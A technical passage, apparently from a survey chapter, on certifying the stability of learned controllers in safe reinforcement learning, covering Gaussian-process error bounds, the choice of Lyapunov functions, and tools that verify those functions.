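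Newer formulas avoid this problem and are also easier to compute, because they use the data actually collected in place of the maximum γₙ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe published one in 2021, and a slightly better one follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's earlier doctoral thesis. For λ below 1 the two agree:

βₙ = B_g + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

For the 100 repeated measurements, this gives β = 5.3 and an error bar of about 0.005. The older theorem with λ = 1 would also be valid, but it would give σ = 0.1 and an error bar of about 0.06. Fiedler and colleagues report that the determinant formula often gives error bars not much wider than those from the usual rules of thumb, though the formula still contains B_g.

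### What happens when β is too small

In practice, most researchers choose a round number for β. Fiedler and colleagues list published uses of 2, 3 and 4, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 in their pendulum experiment. To find out whether such choices cause failures, Fiedler and colleagues ran two tests on one-input functions, each generated from a squared exponential kernel and having a norm of exactly 10.

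One test checked only whether the error bars contained the function. For each of 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, a Gaussian process with the correct kernel was fitted to each of 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2, the function fell outside the error bars at some point on the interval for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, close to the largest possible for this average (about 4,450), so the bars must have held almost always for some functions and almost never for others. This may be because all measurements came from between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole interval. Far from the data, the estimate returns to zero and σ to 1, so the bars allow only values between −2 and 2, but a function with norm 10 can go well beyond that. The average therefore doesn't measure how often β = 2 fails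 close to the data, but a certificate that extends past the data depends on the same kind of extrapolation.

The other test used safe Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a machine through trials. Each input is a setting, such as a controller gain, and the unknown function gives the performance at that setting. The algorithm SafeOpt looks for the best setting but may try only those whose performance is above a safety limit according to the error bars. Fiedler and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table gives the share of runs that tried an unsafe setting and the share that never explored because the error bars were too wide.

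| Choice of β | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% |
| Determinant formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.859% | 3.16% |
| Determinant formula, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Determinant formula, norm overstated as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

On the worst function, SafeOpt broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 and in 1,338 with the understated norm. With the true norm it never broke the limit, although δ = 0.01 allows failures in 1% of runs. The bound with the true norm is therefore valid but conservative, and in nearly a third of runs the algorithm could do nothing. With the understated norm, the failure rate averaged over functions was below 1%, but this does not meet the guarantee, which has to hold for each function separately.

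SafeOpt relies on the same kind of bound as the stability certificate, but it does not learn dynamics, so these percentages do not carry over to the pendulum. The certificate can be false only if an error bar misses the true dynamics by enough to use up the margin in the decrease condition, and the worst-case Lipschitz constants often leave some slack. But the certificate relies on the error bars at every grid point in the level set, while SafeOpt is harmed only by the settings it tries.

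### Where a limit on the norm would have to come from

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive an upper limit on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. The paper reviews many mathematical formulas for the norm. Some work for any kernel, but they need exact values of the function and give only lower limits when applied to finitely many points. A safety argument needs an upper limit before the function is known.

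Other formulas help explain the norm but don't give a number for it. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with large weights on high ones. With the squared exponential kernel, these weights grow so fast that, if ℓ = 1, raising the frequency of a ripple in g from 2 to 4 radians per unit of distance doubles its slope but increases its contribution to the norm about twentyfold. An engineer might know how steep a machine's response can be, but is unlikely to know how strong its fourth harmonic is.

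Choosing a very large limit doesn't solve the problem. Overstating the norm by a factor of two more than doubled the share of SafeOpt runs that never started, and an engineer who doesn't know the norm's rough scale can't easily tell what counts as very large. The engineer also can't tune the limit by trial and error, because the guarantee has to hold from the first experiment.

A function's norm also depends on the kernel, and under a different kernel the same function may have a much larger norm or none at all. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the regression a length scale four times that of the kernel used to generate the functions, safety violations reappeared. With a squared exponential kernel, every function in the RKHS is infinitely smooth. This excludes dry friction, which jumps when the direction of motion reverses, and the error 0.3(x − u), capped at 0.1, which prevented convergence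 in the earlier example.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider it generally harmless to assume that the function is in the RKHS, because common kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. The kernels can do this, but the norm of the approximation can grow without limit as it gets closer. Using an approximation would require a bound on its norm and an allowance for the remaining approximation error.

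### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. If g changes by at most L_g per unit of distance and no measurement is off by more than E, then a measurement yᵢ at zᵢ implies

|g(z) − yᵢ| ≤ E + L_g ‖z − zᵢ‖

for every z. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses this inequality to decide which settings are safe. It keeps the Gaussian process only for choosing which safe setting to try next. A wrong kernel or a small β can then make the search inefficient but not unsafe. The safety guarantee holds with certainty if the two limits are correct.

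In the SafeOpt tests, LoSBO with β = 2 never broke the safety limit, and only 0.018% of runs failed to start. On average, LoSBO covered 90.9% of the distance from the safety limit to the best possible value, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the true norm. Both methods had correct information about the test function. Fiedler and colleagues computed the Lipschitz constant from the function itself and added 10%. There is no proof that LoSBO will eventually explore everything it safely could, and they suspect that it can fail to do so in contrived cases.

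The same inequality gives error bars for a dynamics model, and control engineers have long used it this way. It suits the stability certificate because the grid check already assumes a Lipschitz constant for g. The only new assumption is a bound on the noise, and the norm is no longer needed.

Keeping the error bar small takes a lot of data. With L_g = 0.3, as in the earlier example, and E = 0.02, every state and action that the policy uses must be within 0.27 of a measurement to keep the error bar at 0.1. Under u = −0.7x, about 15 evenly spaced measurements cover the states between −2.3 and 2.3. With four state variables, the same spacing would take more than 50,000. A smooth kernel can need far fewer because it infers the shape of the function from all the measurements together, but that inference depends on the limit on the norm.

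Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. This seems right if the estimate comes from data alone. Fiedler and colleagues also rule out such estimates, because collecting the data would already require safe experiments. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the constant from physics or a detailed simulation instead. For a pendulum whose mass and friction are known to within some range, differentiating the equation of motion gives a limit on how fast the error in the predicted acceleration can change. There is no comparably simple way to derive the norm from physical parameters, so Fiedler's group has the stronger argument wherever the physics is roughly known. For a machine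 with impacts or dry friction, there may be no finite Lipschitz constant, and neither approach works without changes.

### Estimating the norm, or assuming a distribution

No finite data set can prove an upper limit on the norm, because we can always add a narrow bump to the function between the measured points. This leaves the data unchanged and can make the norm as large as we like. Any estimate of the limit therefore needs an assumption that makes such bumps impossible or unlikely.

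Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, generate many random functions that match the measurements to within the noise. They assume that the average norm of such functions is at least the norm of the real function, and add a margin for having generated only finitely many. Tokmak and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the real function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms. They generate 1,000 functions and discard those with the largest norms, fewer than 80 in all. Their estimate is the largest remaining norm, or a neural network's prediction if that is higher. With 99% confidence, this estimate then has a 90% probability of being at least the real function's norm.

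The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions, well within the stated allowance. But the test functions were also sums of kernel bumps with random centres and weights, so the test favoured the assumption. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real rotary pendulum. All settings tried in 30 iterations were safe. This is a useful demonstration on hardware, but 30 iterations are too few to check a probability.

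The paper openly discusses the weakness of this approach. The real function is fixed, nobody can sample from the process that produced it, and the random functions in effect impose a prior belief about it. The risks also accumulate. With the paper's settings, the overall guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is low for a machine that one failure could destroy.

In 2019, Lederer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian approach that assumes g is a random draw from the Gaussian process itself. Then σ is the actual standard deviation of the error, and we can get a joint bound the same way as for 1,000 points. We choose β large enough for a fine grid, and use a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability to cover the points in between. This approach needs no limit on the norm. A random draw from a Gaussian process almost never belongs to the corresponding RKHS,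 as Scampicchio and colleagues note, so the Bayesian bound covers rougher functions than the norm-based one.

The probability now has a different meaning because it averages over functions as well as noise. In the SafeOpt test with the understated norm, a guarantee of at most 1% failures on average over the 100 functions would have held, even though one function failed in 13% of runs. A manufacturer with thousands of different machines might find this acceptable. For the owner of a single machine, that depends on whether the prior describes the machine, which the owner can only partly check from the data.

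As of 2025 the problem remained open in practice. Scampicchio and colleagues write that bounds covering the whole domain depend on quantities that are usually unknown, and that engineers typically choose β by a rule of thumb. They consider the resulting error bars very useful in control. This is compatible with the SafeOpt results, where β = 2 was safe in about 96% of runs. But a β chosen this way does not justify the probability 1 − δ in the stability theorem.

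### Neural networks and tests on held-out data

The computation time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so neural networks are often more practical for large data sets. A single network gives no error bar, so a common remedy is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. σ is large where their predictions differ widely.

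Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a sensible warning sign, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share their data and often their design. Suppose five networks learn the torque gravity exerts on a pendulum, which is proportional to sin θ, from data within 20 degrees of upright. In that range sin θ differs from θ by at most about 2%, and all five may learn something close to a straight line. At 60 degrees a straight line is 21% too high, so the networks could agree closely and all be wrong. No result like the norm-based bound converts the spread of an ordinary ensemble into an error bar that holds everywhere.

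Recalibration adjusts the error bars using data the model has not seen. If two-sigma bars contain only 80% of the held-out transitions, we can increase β until they contain 95%. This corrects a model that is overconfident overall, but the average coverage can be right even when the bars are much too wide in one region and too narrow in another.

Conformal prediction adds a proven guarantee to the same idea. It divides the model's error on each of n held-out transitions by σ to get a score, then sets β to the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If the next transition comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so its error is within βσ with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out transitions and α = 0.05, β is the 95th smallest score. The proof needs no assumption about the kernel, the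 norm or the distribution of the errors, and the model can be any neural network. Scampicchio and colleagues mention the method as a fast, promising alternative for calibration.

The guarantee covers one new transition, but the stability proof needs coverage at every state and action. Adding up the risk at each step extends the guarantee to more steps but requires a lot of data. To cover 1,000 steps with 99% probability, each step may fail with probability 1 in 100,000, so the rank formula needs at least 99,999 held-out transitions. Treating a whole trajectory as one data point, scored by its worst step, needs only 99 trajectories. But this covers only the states that one fixed policy tends to visit, while a grid check needs the error bars to hold throughout the level set.

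In reinforcement learning the policy changes, so new transitions no longer come from the same distribution as the old data. Suppose the error bars hold for 99.9% of transitions with |x| below 1 but only half of those beyond. If 1% of the old data lie beyond 1, overall coverage is 99.4%. If a new policy spends 40% of its time there, coverage falls to about 80%, although the model and its error bars are the same. Giving more weight to held-out transitions that resemble the new ones can correct for this, but only if the old data include such states and we know how much more often the new policy will visit them, which depends on the dynamics we are trying to learn.

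Policy optimisation can undermine coverage even in familiar states. The optimiser selects actions with a low upper bound U on the next value of v, and a bound can be low because the action is good or because the model is wrong in a favourable direction. If each of 100 candidate actions has an independent 1% chance that its error bar misses the true value, the chance of at least one miss is 63%, and the optimiser tends to select an action whose bar has missed in the favourable direction. A bound that holds at all states and actions at once avoids this problem because there are no false bounds to select.

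## Finding a Lyapunov function and checking it everywhere

Valid error bars are of little use without a Lyapunov function v. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in their theory that v is given, but acknowledge that suitable functions are generally not easy to find. The proof can certify only level sets of v, so if these fit the true region of attraction poorly, most of that region stays uncertified, however accurate the model is.

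Take the pendulum whose motor can produce at most half of mgl, and let v be a weighted sum of the squared angle and the squared angular velocity. At 35 degrees, the pendulum can return to upright if it is already moving back fast enough. But v is smaller for a pendulum at rest at 35 degrees, so any level set that contains the moving pendulum also contains the resting one, which starts to fall and leaves the set. With this v, we cannot certify any state beyond 30 degrees. To certify such states, we need a v that is lower for a tilted pendulum moving back toward upright than for one at rest at the same angle.

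The loss can get much worse with more state variables. If the region of attraction is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, the largest disc inside it covers a tenth of its area. With six state variables, if the region is an ellipsoid ten times as long in five directions as in the sixth, the largest ball inside it fills one part in 100,000 of its volume.

In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) showed how much the choice of v can matter. They used the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables and a known region of attraction. The same checking procedure certified 83% of that region with a v from an established polynomial method, but only 37% with a simpler v.

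### Energy and linear models

For mechanical systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the energy of the prior model as a candidate. A pendulum that has to stay upright needs a modified version, because its potential energy is highest there. Suppose the policy is u = −kθ − dθ′, so that the motor acts like a spring and a damper, and ignore the torque limit. We can then use

v = ½ml²θ′² + ½kθ² − mgl(1 − cos θ),

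which is positive away from upright if k is greater than mgl. Its rate of change is −(λ + d)θ′².

This rate is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the end of a swing. We can still prove convergence if we know the dynamics exactly, because the pendulum cannot remain at rest anywhere except upright. But if the model is uncertain, a small error is enough to break the proof. Suppose m = 1 kg, l = 1 m and λ + d = 1 in the same units, and the pendulum starts from rest with an acceleration of 1 radian per second squared. Over a 0.01-second time step, friction and damping remove about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ joules. A 1% model error in the torque can add 5 × 10⁻⁷ joules, so v may rise.

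Adding a small multiple of θθ′ to v makes v fall even when the pendulum pauses. It also makes v lower when the pendulum is moving back toward upright, as the 35-degree example required.

Standard adaptive controllers for robot arms also rely on an energy-like function. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, point out that the proof requires equations of motion that are known except for a few parameters. Such equations do not describe elastic joints or friction that depends on past motion well. On a two-joint arm, they report that tracking error fell by 41% under normal friction, and that most of the improvement on the arm came from replacing the energy-like function with a learned one.

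Another source of v is the linear approximation of the closed loop near the target, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ. If this linear system is stable, the sum of squared distances along its trajectory,

v(x) = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖² + ‖A²x‖² + …,

is finite and falls by ‖x‖² at every step. It is a quadratic function that a computer can find by solving a matrix equation. For the loop that maps (a, b) to (2b, 0), it gives a² + b² + 4b², or a² + 5b². This is the Lyapunov function that worked for this loop earlier, where the plain squared distance failed.

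The quadratic function is reliable only close to the target, so we have to check how far from the target it still decreases. The linear model can also introduce error. In *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) learn a linear model in an enlarged set of coordinates, compute a quadratic function from it, and penalise the policy during training when the function increases. They prove stability only for the linear model. If the learned model is unstable without control, their algorithm scales it down before computing the quadratic function, so the function may fit a more stable system than the one that produced the data.

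Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere. All trajectories of the system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ converge to the origin, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. The simple function ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² works, but few people would guess it.

### Value functions and discounting

Reinforcement learning often computes a candidate for v anyway. The value function of a policy gives the total cost that the policy will incur from each starting state. If r is the cost of a single step and there is no discounting, then

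v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x))),

so v falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. Berkenkamp and colleagues conclude that value functions are Lyapunov functions if the cost is positive everywhere except at the target, and they use value functions in their experiments. (The inequality in their derivation is printed the wrong way round, but without discounting the conclusion is right.)

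The total cost must also be finite, which is almost the same as assuming stability. If the cost stays above some positive amount outside each neighbourhood of the target, a trajectory with finite total cost can spend only finitely many steps outside that neighbourhood. So we can't use the exact value function to find out whether a policy is stable. In practice, we compute an approximation and test whether it falls. If the approximation is off by up to e, it may fall by as little as r − 2e in one step, where r is the cost of that step, so the test can fail near the target, where the cost goes to zero.

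Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount. They multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that costs in the distant future count for little. The value function then satisfies v(x) = r + γv(next state), which we can rearrange to

v(next state) = (v(x) − r)/γ.

The value at the next state is less than v(x) exactly when the immediate cost r is greater than (1 − γ)v(x). With γ = 0.99, for example, r must be more than 1% of v(x).

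A finite discounted value does not imply stability. Suppose the next state is 1.05x, the cost is x² and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The discounted costs add up to v = x²/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05²), or about 129x². This value is finite, and it is positive whenever x is not zero, but the state grows by 5% per step and is more than 130 times as large after 100 steps. The value v rises at every step because the immediate cost x² is far below (1 − γ)v, which is about 12.9x².

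An optimal policy can also let the state diverge. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) repeats an example from the control literature in which a state x and control input u lead to the next state 2x + u, at a cost of x² + u² per step. Control adds to the cost now, while letting the state grow adds more later, but discounting gives later costs less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.3, the optimal policy lets the state grow by 8% per step. It is stable only if γ is above 1/3.

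*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a weaker kind of stability for general nonlinear systems. It makes assumptions about how well the inputs can control the system and how well the cost reflects the system's state. For any bounded set of starting states and any neighbourhood of the target, optimal control then brings the state into the neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1. The paper also proves stronger stability under stronger assumptions. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which discounted optimal control makes the target asymptotically stable. These results apply to optimal control, but a learned policy is usually only approximately optimal.

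General conditions on γ can be stricter than necessary. For the system 2x + u, Long and colleagues report that a condition from Postoyan's group certifies stability only for γ above 0.809. The inequality r > (1 − γ)v gives a lower threshold. The immediate cost r is at least x², and the discounted value v is at most the undiscounted value, about 4.24x², so v falls whenever γ is above 0.764. With the exact discounted value, the inequality holds for every γ above 1/3, the true limit for stability.

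With more state variables, even the exact discounted value function of a stable loop may fail the test. For the loop that maps (a, b) to (2b, 0), with cost a² + b² and γ = 0.5, the value function is a² + 3b². Starting from (0, 1), it rises from 3 to 4 in the first step, although the state reaches the origin in the second. For this loop, the value function falls everywhere only if γ is above 0.75.

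None of this makes the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues unsafe, even though its objective uses discounted costs. Their certificate requires v to decrease at every grid point, however v was obtained. If a value function is unsuitable, it fails this check, and the certified region is small or empty.

### Letting v rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues relax the requirement that v fall at every step. Their generalised Lyapunov function looks M steps ahead, to the states x₁ to x_M, and requires

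(σ₁v(x₁) + … + σ_M v(x_M))/M < v(x).

The weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1, so v must fall below its current value within the next M steps. With M = 2 and weights of 0 and 2, the condition compares the current value with the value two steps later. The squared distance passes this test for the loop (2b, 0), because every state reaches the origin within two steps.

With M = 2 and well-chosen weights, the certified limit on γ for the system 2x + u drops from 0.809 to 0.623, and it approaches 1/3 as M grows. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues add a neural network to the value function. They train this network and a second one, which chooses the weights, to satisfy the multi-step condition. They tested the method on a pendulum with torque limited to a fifth of mgl, so it had to swing back and forth to reach upright. They report that earlier methods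 could usually verify stability only in a small region around upright. With M = 15, their function satisfied the condition at all 10,000 sampled states, and a similar test on a cart with a swinging pole found no violations at a million states.

Testing sampled states provides evidence that the Lyapunov condition holds everywhere, but doesn't prove it. If the 10,000 states were independent and uniformly distributed, we could be 95% confident that violations occupy less than 0.03% of the state space. For this pendulum, violations could still fill a square about 0.17 radians wide and 0.17 radians per second high. The test also excluded a small ball around the target, because reinforcement learning policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it.

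In a separate experiment, Long and colleagues trained the policy and v together, then used a verifier to prove the multi-step condition with fixed weights and at most three steps. Increasing M from 1 to 3 roughly doubled the certified area for a pendulum, from 42.9 to 89.6, but increased the certified volume for a flying robot with six state variables by only about 10%. Verification also took longer.

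Requiring the Lyapunov function v to decrease over several steps, rather than at every step, has disadvantages for a learned model. Because v may rise temporarily, a level set is no longer forward invariant, so the states just outside it have to be safe too. The check also needs predictions M steps ahead, and the model's errors compound over those steps, which the one-step certificate avoids.

### Training a neural network as v

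If physics and value functions do not provide a good v, we can train a neural network to represent one. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed this Lyapunov neural network in 2018. Their v is the squared length of the network's output, and they build each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. This makes v zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so training only has to make v fall.

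Training is a classification task. The procedure starts with a small level set that is already certified and simulates the closed loop from states slightly outside it. A state is labelled safe if the loop enters the certified set from there. The network then learns to place the safe states inside its level set and the others outside, with a penalty wherever v does not decrease. Repeating this lets the level set grow into the shape of the true region of attraction, which Richards and colleagues demonstrated on a simulated pendulum. The simulations have to start from states that may be unsafe, so the method needs known dynamics or a trustworthy simulator.

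The training objective also matters, because the fraction of states where v falls is a poor measure of the size of the certified region. If v falls at 99% of states but the remaining 1% have low values of v, no large level set is free of violations. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) therefore count a grid state as a success only if v falls there and at every grid state where v is no higher. Maximising this count directly enlarges the certified level set. Their v is the sum of a quadratic function and a squared network output, so it is also positive by construction.

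Chang, Roohi and Gao popularised a different training method in 2019, in which a learner and a falsifier take turns. The learner adjusts the network to reduce violations at a finite set of states. The falsifier then searches the whole region for a state where v is not positive or does not fall. The learner adds any such state to its data and trains again. If the falsifier proves that no such state exists, v is a Lyapunov function on that region, usually apart from a small neighbourhood of the target.

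The loop is not guaranteed to end with a valid function, and progress depends partly on how many violations the falsifier returns. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a falsifier that returns one violation from each part of the state space where the network fails. Early in training on the three-variable Lorenz system, it found 221 violations in 12 seconds, while two other verifiers each stopped after finding one in about two seconds.

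### The cost of checking every state

The grid check from the 2017 paper quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables q grows. Distance in that paper is the sum of the absolute differences, so on a regular grid the centre of a cell is q half-spacings away from the nearest grid point. To keep this distance at τ, the spacing must be 2τ/q. If each state variable covers an interval of length 2, we need q/τ points per variable and (q/τ)^q in total. With τ = 0.01, this gives:

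| State variables | Grid points | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | less than a millisecond |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 26 seconds |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 years |

A pendulum has two state variables, while a quadrotor that can move freely in space usually has twelve. With twelve variables, the formula gives about 9 × 10³⁶ grid points. A coarser grid needs fewer points, but the margin it requires may be larger than the decrease in v.

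Branch and bound saves work by using large boxes of states wherever v clearly falls. It computes an upper bound on the change in v over a whole box. If the bound is negative, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise, it splits the box and checks each part.

We can do this by hand for the loop xₜ₊₁ = xₜ³ with v = x², on states from 0.1 to 0.9. On a box from a to b, v is at least a² at the current state and at most b⁶ at the next, so v falls throughout the box if b⁶ < a². The whole interval and its two halves fail this test. Of the four quarters, only the one from 0.7 to 0.9 fails, and splitting it in half completes the proof with five boxes. A uniform grid would need about 250 points because it applies the same worst-case margin everywhere, including near 0.1, where v falls by only 0.01.

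For neural networks, the difficult part is computing tight bounds over a box. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes linear upper and lower bounds layer by layer and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Yang and colleagues used it in 2024 to verify a policy and v that they had trained together, after a less compute-intensive gradient-based search had removed most violations. Their test systems include a pendulum and the flying robot with six state variables that Long and colleagues also used.

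Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers try to prove that no state in the region satisfies a logical formula, in this case "v does not fall". The solver dReal can handle functions such as sine and tanh. If it finds no violation, that proves v falls throughout the region, but a state it reports as a violation may only come close to being one, because dReal works with a small numerical tolerance. Near the target, v barely changes, so every state comes close to a violation. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos handle these states separately, using bounds on the first and second derivatives of the dynamics to choose a quadratic part of v that guarantees v falls there.

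Mixed-integer programming suits networks made of rectified linear units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable records which case applies to each unit, and everything else is linear. The solver can then find the largest possible change in v exactly, apart from rounding error, but the number of combinations of cases can double with each added unit. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* meets this requirement by using a neural network as the dynamics model.

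Sum-of-squares programming applies when the dynamics and v are polynomials. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, which a standard optimiser can do by searching for a suitable matrix. For a polynomial of degree four, this matrix has 231 rows when there are 20 state variables and more than 125,000 when there are 500. In tests by Zanotta and colleagues, the method could handle at most 20 state variables within ten minutes.

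Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a candidate Lyapunov function v made of rectified linear units is co-NP-complete. Roughly, if v is invalid, a single bad state proves it, but every known method for proving that no bad states exist can take exponential time. Individual problems can still be much easier than the worst case.

Their tool, Hyperlyve, relies on such a v being linear on each of many small regions with flat sides. Within each region, the gradient of v is constant, and v is positive throughout if it is positive at the corners. The dynamics are therefore the only nonlinear function left to bound. The table gives their comparison's run times, in seconds, for finding and proving a Lyapunov function. Fossil and LyZNet both use dReal. Li and colleagues' method uses α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor, and its two figures are for preparation and proof.

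| System (state variables) | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller (2) | 703 | 318 | 395 + 200 | 11 |
| Lorenz system (3) | over 1 hour | 251 | 269 + 156 | 43 |
| Two-joint arm with neural controller (4) | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no usable result | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model (10) | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 77 |

These are the developers' own benchmarks, and the tools do not all solve the same problem. Fossil and Hyperlyve must certify an entire region that the user specifies, while LyZNet and Li and colleagues' method look for a region they can certify. The networks also differ in size and type. Still, Hyperlyve's lead over the dReal-based tools on the pendulum is too large for small differences in set-up to explain. Its advantage was less consistent when the tools only had to check a finished v. On the Lorenz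 system, Hyperlyve took 11.7 seconds and a verifier called Vibecheck took 8.4. On the arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds, and neither Vibecheck nor α,β-CROWN finished within an hour.

The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to what these tools can handle. The arm took about forty times as long as the epidemic model, although it has fewer than half as many state variables. Its equations of motion are more complicated, and its v had 3,010 linear regions, compared with 107 for the epidemic model. The certified region for the arm was small, with each joint within 22.5 degrees of its target and turning at less than 0.4 radians per second.

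### Statistical certificates

SCORE replaces the proof with a statistical estimate of the largest rate at which v changes anywhere in the level set. A small set around the target needs a separate analysis. Elsewhere, many random searches start at different states and move toward higher rates of change, with some noise so that they do not all stop at the same local maximum. SCORE divides the results into groups and keeps the highest rate from each. It fits an extreme value distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, then computes an upper confidence bound for that limit. If the bound is negative and the distribution fits the data well enough, SCORE accepts the level set.

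The stated confidence holds only if the searches explored the level set well enough. Zanotta and colleagues say they cannot generally verify this from a finite run, and call the result a conditional certificate. If v rises only on a narrow peak that no search climbs, the maxima can fit the distribution perfectly and the bound will still be wrong.

On the Van der Pol oscillator, SCORE was a little more cautious than sum-of-squares programming, an exact method. With the same polynomial v, SCORE certified 83% of the true region at a nominal confidence of 99%, while sum-of-squares programming certified 95%.

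SCORE also accepted a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. In the same test, three combinations of a neural v with an SMT solver handled at most 2, 2 and 10 state variables. But the test system was linear, and a computer can determine whether a linear system of that size is stable in about a second by calculating the eigenvalues of its matrix. The result shows that the searches remain practical in high dimensions, but it is weak evidence that they would find the worst state of a complicated nonlinear system with 500 variables.

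### Carrying the proof over to the real system

The run times above are for systems with known equations. SCORE also assumes known dynamics, as do Long and colleagues' formal proofs. If we run the same tools on a learned model without allowing for its error, they prove only that the model is stable.

The allowance is the continuous-time counterpart of the term L_v βσ in the grid check. In continuous time, v changes at the rate ∇v · f, where ∇v is its gradient. If f̂ is the learned model and its error is at most ε, then

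∇v · f ≤ ∇v · f̂ + ‖∇v‖ε.

The Lyapunov function v decreases on the real system if it decreases along the model at a rate greater than ‖∇v‖ε, where ε bounds the model error. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's stability margin has this form.

Zhou and colleagues extended the learner-and-falsifier approach to unknown dynamics in 2022. According to Cirrincione and Fagiolini, Zhou's group learns the dynamics with a neural network, proves stability for the network and uses Lipschitz bounds to transfer the proof to the real system. Such bounds can provide ε. Suppose the network matches the true dynamics to within 0.02 at every measured state, both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, and no state is more than 0.05 from a measurement. Between any state and its nearest measurement, each function can change by at most 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, so ε = 0.02 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.17. Like the Lipschitz error bars in the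 previous section, this requires a known Lipschitz constant for the real system and closely spaced measurements.

The steeper the gradient of v, the larger this allowance must be. For the networks that Cirrincione and Fagiolini use, the guaranteed limit on the gradient is about 600 within a distance of 3 from the origin. With that limit, a model error of 0.01 could add 6 to the rate of change of v. The actual gradient may be far smaller at most states, so local bounds help here as they do in the grid check. Hyperlyve's regions would suit this because the gradient is constant on each of them, which makes ‖∇v‖ε easy to calculate.

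With a learned model, model error is also the main reason the check leaves out a region around the target. With known equations, Hyperlyve leaves out only states within about 10⁻⁶ of the target, while the other tools in its comparison leave out states within distances ranging from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1. A learned model's error bar usually makes this region much larger, and a more precise solver cannot shrink it, so we still rely on the initial safe policy there.

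## The initial safe policy and the region it is known to stabilise

Besides believable error bars and a good Lyapunov function, the method needs a safe place for the agent to begin: a policy π₀ and a set of states S₀ from which π₀ is known, before any learning, to stabilise the system. In their 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues make this assumption about the real dynamics f, not the prior model. They do not require π₀ to be safe outside S₀, so it can be a mediocre policy that works only close to the target.

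The agent has to know which states π₀ works from. In the pendulum experiment of the 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues specify S₀ as all angles up to 5 degrees and all velocities up to 10 degrees per second. Strictly, this rectangle does not satisfy the paper's assumption that S₀ is a level set of the Lyapunov function v. A pendulum at 5 degrees that is still moving outward leaves the rectangle at once. It may well return to upright, but the proof requires a set that the closed-loop system never leaves, such as the largest level set inside the rectangle, provided that v falls throughout it.

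### Why learning cannot start without it

In the one-variable example, the prior model predicts a next state of 1.2x + u. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the predicted next state is 0.5x, so |x| should fall by 0.5|x|. Suppose that before any measurements the error bar βσ is 0.4 + 0.2x². This is larger than 0.5|x| at every x, so the grid check certifies nothing, however fine the grid.

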